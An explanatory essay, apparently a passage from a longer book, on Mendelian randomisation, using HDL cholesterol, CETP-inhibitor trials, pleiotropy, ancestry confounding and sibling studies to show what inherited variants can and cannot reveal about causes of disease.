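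Ronald Fisher, who worked on genetics for most of his life, saw that inheritance resembled his own method of randomising experiments. In a lecture published in 1952 he said that the offspring of a mating had been "beautifully randomised by the meiotic process", meiosis being the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. In 1986 the Dutch nutrition researcher Martijn Katan proposed using inherited variants to test whether low cholesterol causes cancer. People with low cholesterol seemed to get more cancer, but an undetected cancer might itself lower cholesterol. A tumour can't change the genes a person was born with, so if low cholesterol causes cancer, people who inherit a variant that lowers cholesterol should get more cancer, and otherwise they shouldn't. George Davey Smith and Shah Ebrahim made the approach widely known in 2003 under the name Mendelian randomisation, after Gregor Mendel,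 who worked out the rules of inheritance.

The variant corresponds to the letter inviting people to a colonoscopy, and the trait it changes corresponds to the colonoscopy, so the reasoning is the same and the method needs the same assumptions.

### Good cholesterol that did no good

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. People with more of it in low-density particles (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density particles (HDL) have fewer, so doctors came to call HDL "good cholesterol". Drug companies spent a lot of money on ways to raise it.

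Benjamin Voight and colleagues tested the idea with genes in 2012, in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*. They used a variant of LIPG, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry the variant, which raises their HDL but barely changes their other blood fats. Based on the association between HDL and heart attacks in observational studies, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks. In a comparison of roughly 21,000 people who had had a heart attack with 95,000 who hadn't, carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of non-carriers, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

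They then combined 14 variants that affect HDL and did the same for LDL. The table gives the odds ratio for a heart attack when the cholesterol is one standard deviation higher.

| | In ordinary observational studies | From genes |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The LDL row shows that the method can find an effect when there is one. For HDL, the genetic interval excludes the observational estimate of 0.62, so most of the apparent protection must come from something else, probably factors such as weight, exercise and other blood fats. The genetic estimate for LDL is larger than the observational one, and the usual explanation is that a variant acts from birth while a blood test measures LDL on a single day.

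Companies meanwhile tested drugs that raise HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. All four trials below assigned the drug or a placebo at random.

| Drug and year of results | Patients | Change in HDL | Heart attacks and related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib, 2012 | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | No clear difference |
| Evacetrapib, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% | No clear difference |
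| Anacetrapib, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | 9% fewer |

Doubling HDL did almost nothing for patients, which agrees well with the genetic evidence. The exception, anacetrapib, had a modest benefit, but it also lowered the harmful kinds of cholesterol by about enough to explain that benefit. In 2025, researchers published a large trial of obicetrapib, a newer drug in the family, and led with the result that it lowered LDL by about a third.

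Torcetrapib is a problem for the view that trials settle such questions and genetic evidence is only suggestive. The drug raised patients' blood pressure as well as their HDL, and more of them died. The trial gave a sound answer about the drug, but it broke the exclusion condition as a test of HDL. The company could randomise only the pill, not HDL itself, and the pill could harm the heart by a route that had nothing to do with HDL.

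### Where the toss gives no protection

Genes have the same problem because one gene can do several things, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Many variants that raise HDL also lower other blood fats, which is why Voight and colleagues gave so much attention to LIPG. Children also inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so chance assigns the variant under study together with whatever lies next to it.

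Having many variants helps, because if each works only through HDL, their effects on heart attacks should be proportional to their effects on HDL. If one variant raises HDL by 2 units and lowers risk by 4%, and another raises it by 3 units and lowers risk by 6%, then a third that raises it by 1 unit and lowers risk by 8% probably also affects risk in some other way. This check fails if most of the variants share the same side effect, because their estimates will then agree but be wrong.

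Ancestry causes a different problem. The toss is fair within a family, but it only selects from the parents' copies, and those vary from place to place. In 2005 Catarina Campbell and colleagues found that among European Americans, a variant that lets adults digest milk was associated with being tall. The variant is more common in northern Europe, where people are also taller. When the researchers matched people by where their grandparents came from, most of the association disappeared, so ancestry was a confounder, much as illness was when doctors chose the patients.

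Parents' genes can also affect a child who doesn't inherit them. Augustine Kong and colleagues showed this in 2018 with about 21,600 Icelanders, in *The nature of nurture*. The gene copies that parents had not passed on predicted how far the child went in school, about 30% as strongly as the copies the child inherited. The child doesn't carry those copies, so they can't act inside the child's body. Presumably parents with variants linked to more schooling were themselves better educated and brought up their children accordingly, though some of the effect may come from educated people tending to marry one another. Either way, a study that compares unrelated people will attribute some of the parents' influence to the child's own genes.

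### Brothers and sisters

Full siblings have the same parents, the same ancestry and roughly the same upbringing. When one inherits a variant and the other doesn't, the difference is due to chance. Comparing siblings therefore works like the paired coin tosses that Gosset proposed for the milk experiment.

Ben Brumpton and colleagues tried this in 2020 with 61,008 siblings from Norway and Britain. Among unrelated people, genetic variants for being taller and for being thinner both seemed to lead to more education. Between siblings, these effects shrank to almost nothing, but the effects of body weight on diabetes and high blood pressure remained. In 2022, Laurence Howe and colleagues studied 178,086 siblings and found that genetic associations with education, height and smoking were smaller within families than in the general population, while associations with LDL cholesterol hardly changed.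 So these two problems probably affect results about cholesterol less than results about schooling.

Sibling studies need far more people. If 2.6% of people carry the LIPG variant, only about 5% of couples include a carrier, and about half of their pairs of children differ, so only about 26 in every 1,000 sibling pairs are useful. Siblings also influence one another, and comparing them doesn't remove pleiotropy, because the sibling who inherits a variant inherits all its effects.

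When researchers have the parents' genes too, they know the exact odds of what a child inherits, which makes this the closest to a die roll of the natural assignments described here. If one parent has A and B and the other has two Bs, their child has a 50% chance of inheriting an A, whatever the family's habits or social class. In 2020, Stephen Bates and colleagues used this to build a Fisher-style test for family data, with probabilities that come from inheritance and not from a model of the disease.

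### Too many papers

Most published studies instead use tables that large genetic projects put on the web, which list how strongly each of millions of variants is associated with a trait. A researcher can take one table for coffee drinking and another for arthritis, run free software, and have an answer within minutes without meeting a patient. If someone pairs 20 traits with 50 diseases and none of the traits causes any of the diseases, about 50 of the 1,000 pairs will still look like discoveries at the conventional 5% threshold.

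In 2024 Stefan Stender, Helene Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith, who had done as much as anyone to popularise the method, wrote of a "deluge of papers and misleading findings". The same year, Stephen Burgess and colleagues, who develop the method's statistics, wrote of a credibility crisis. Other kinds of research that rely on public data have the same problem. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues reported that journals had published about four papers a year until 2021 that each linked a single factor to a disease in one American health survey, and 190 such papers in the first nine months or so of 2024. When Suchak's team took 28 of these findings about depression and allowed for the number of tests, only 13 remained statistically significant.

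None of this makes the assignment of genes at conception less random, but it does make a single published estimate weak evidence, particularly for a trait like coffee drinking, where nobody knows how most of the variants work. The method works best when the variant is in the gene for a protein that a drug would block. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans with a broken copy of a gene called PCSK9 had 28% lower LDL and 88% less heart disease. Drugs that block the same protein later prevented heart attacks in randomised trials, though the main trial found only a 15% reduction in its combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Its patients were already ill and took the drug for about two years, while Cohen's carriers had lifelong low LDL.

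### Interventions that nobody intended

A landlord who signed up with the Lambeth Company wasn't studying cholera, and a cell divides without any intention. Whether or not we should say that nature intervenes, both events changed what somebody was exposed to and, as far as anyone can tell, weren't tied to much else that affected the outcome. The draft lottery was the only one of these assignments that people designed to be random, but it had a visible fault in the mixing.

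Planning does help after the assignment, because an experimenter can arrange for blinding. Snow had something like blinding by luck, because his Londoners didn't know whose water they drank. The drafted men knew their numbers, and they can't be blinded afterwards. Most people don't know which genetic variants they carry, but a variant may affect the body in ways researchers haven't found.

Careful design doesn't guarantee that a trial meets the exclusion condition, however. The placebo-controlled torcetrapib trial had 15,067 patients, but it couldn't separate the effects of raising HDL from those of raising blood pressure. The LIPG variant was probably the better intervention for testing what HDL does.
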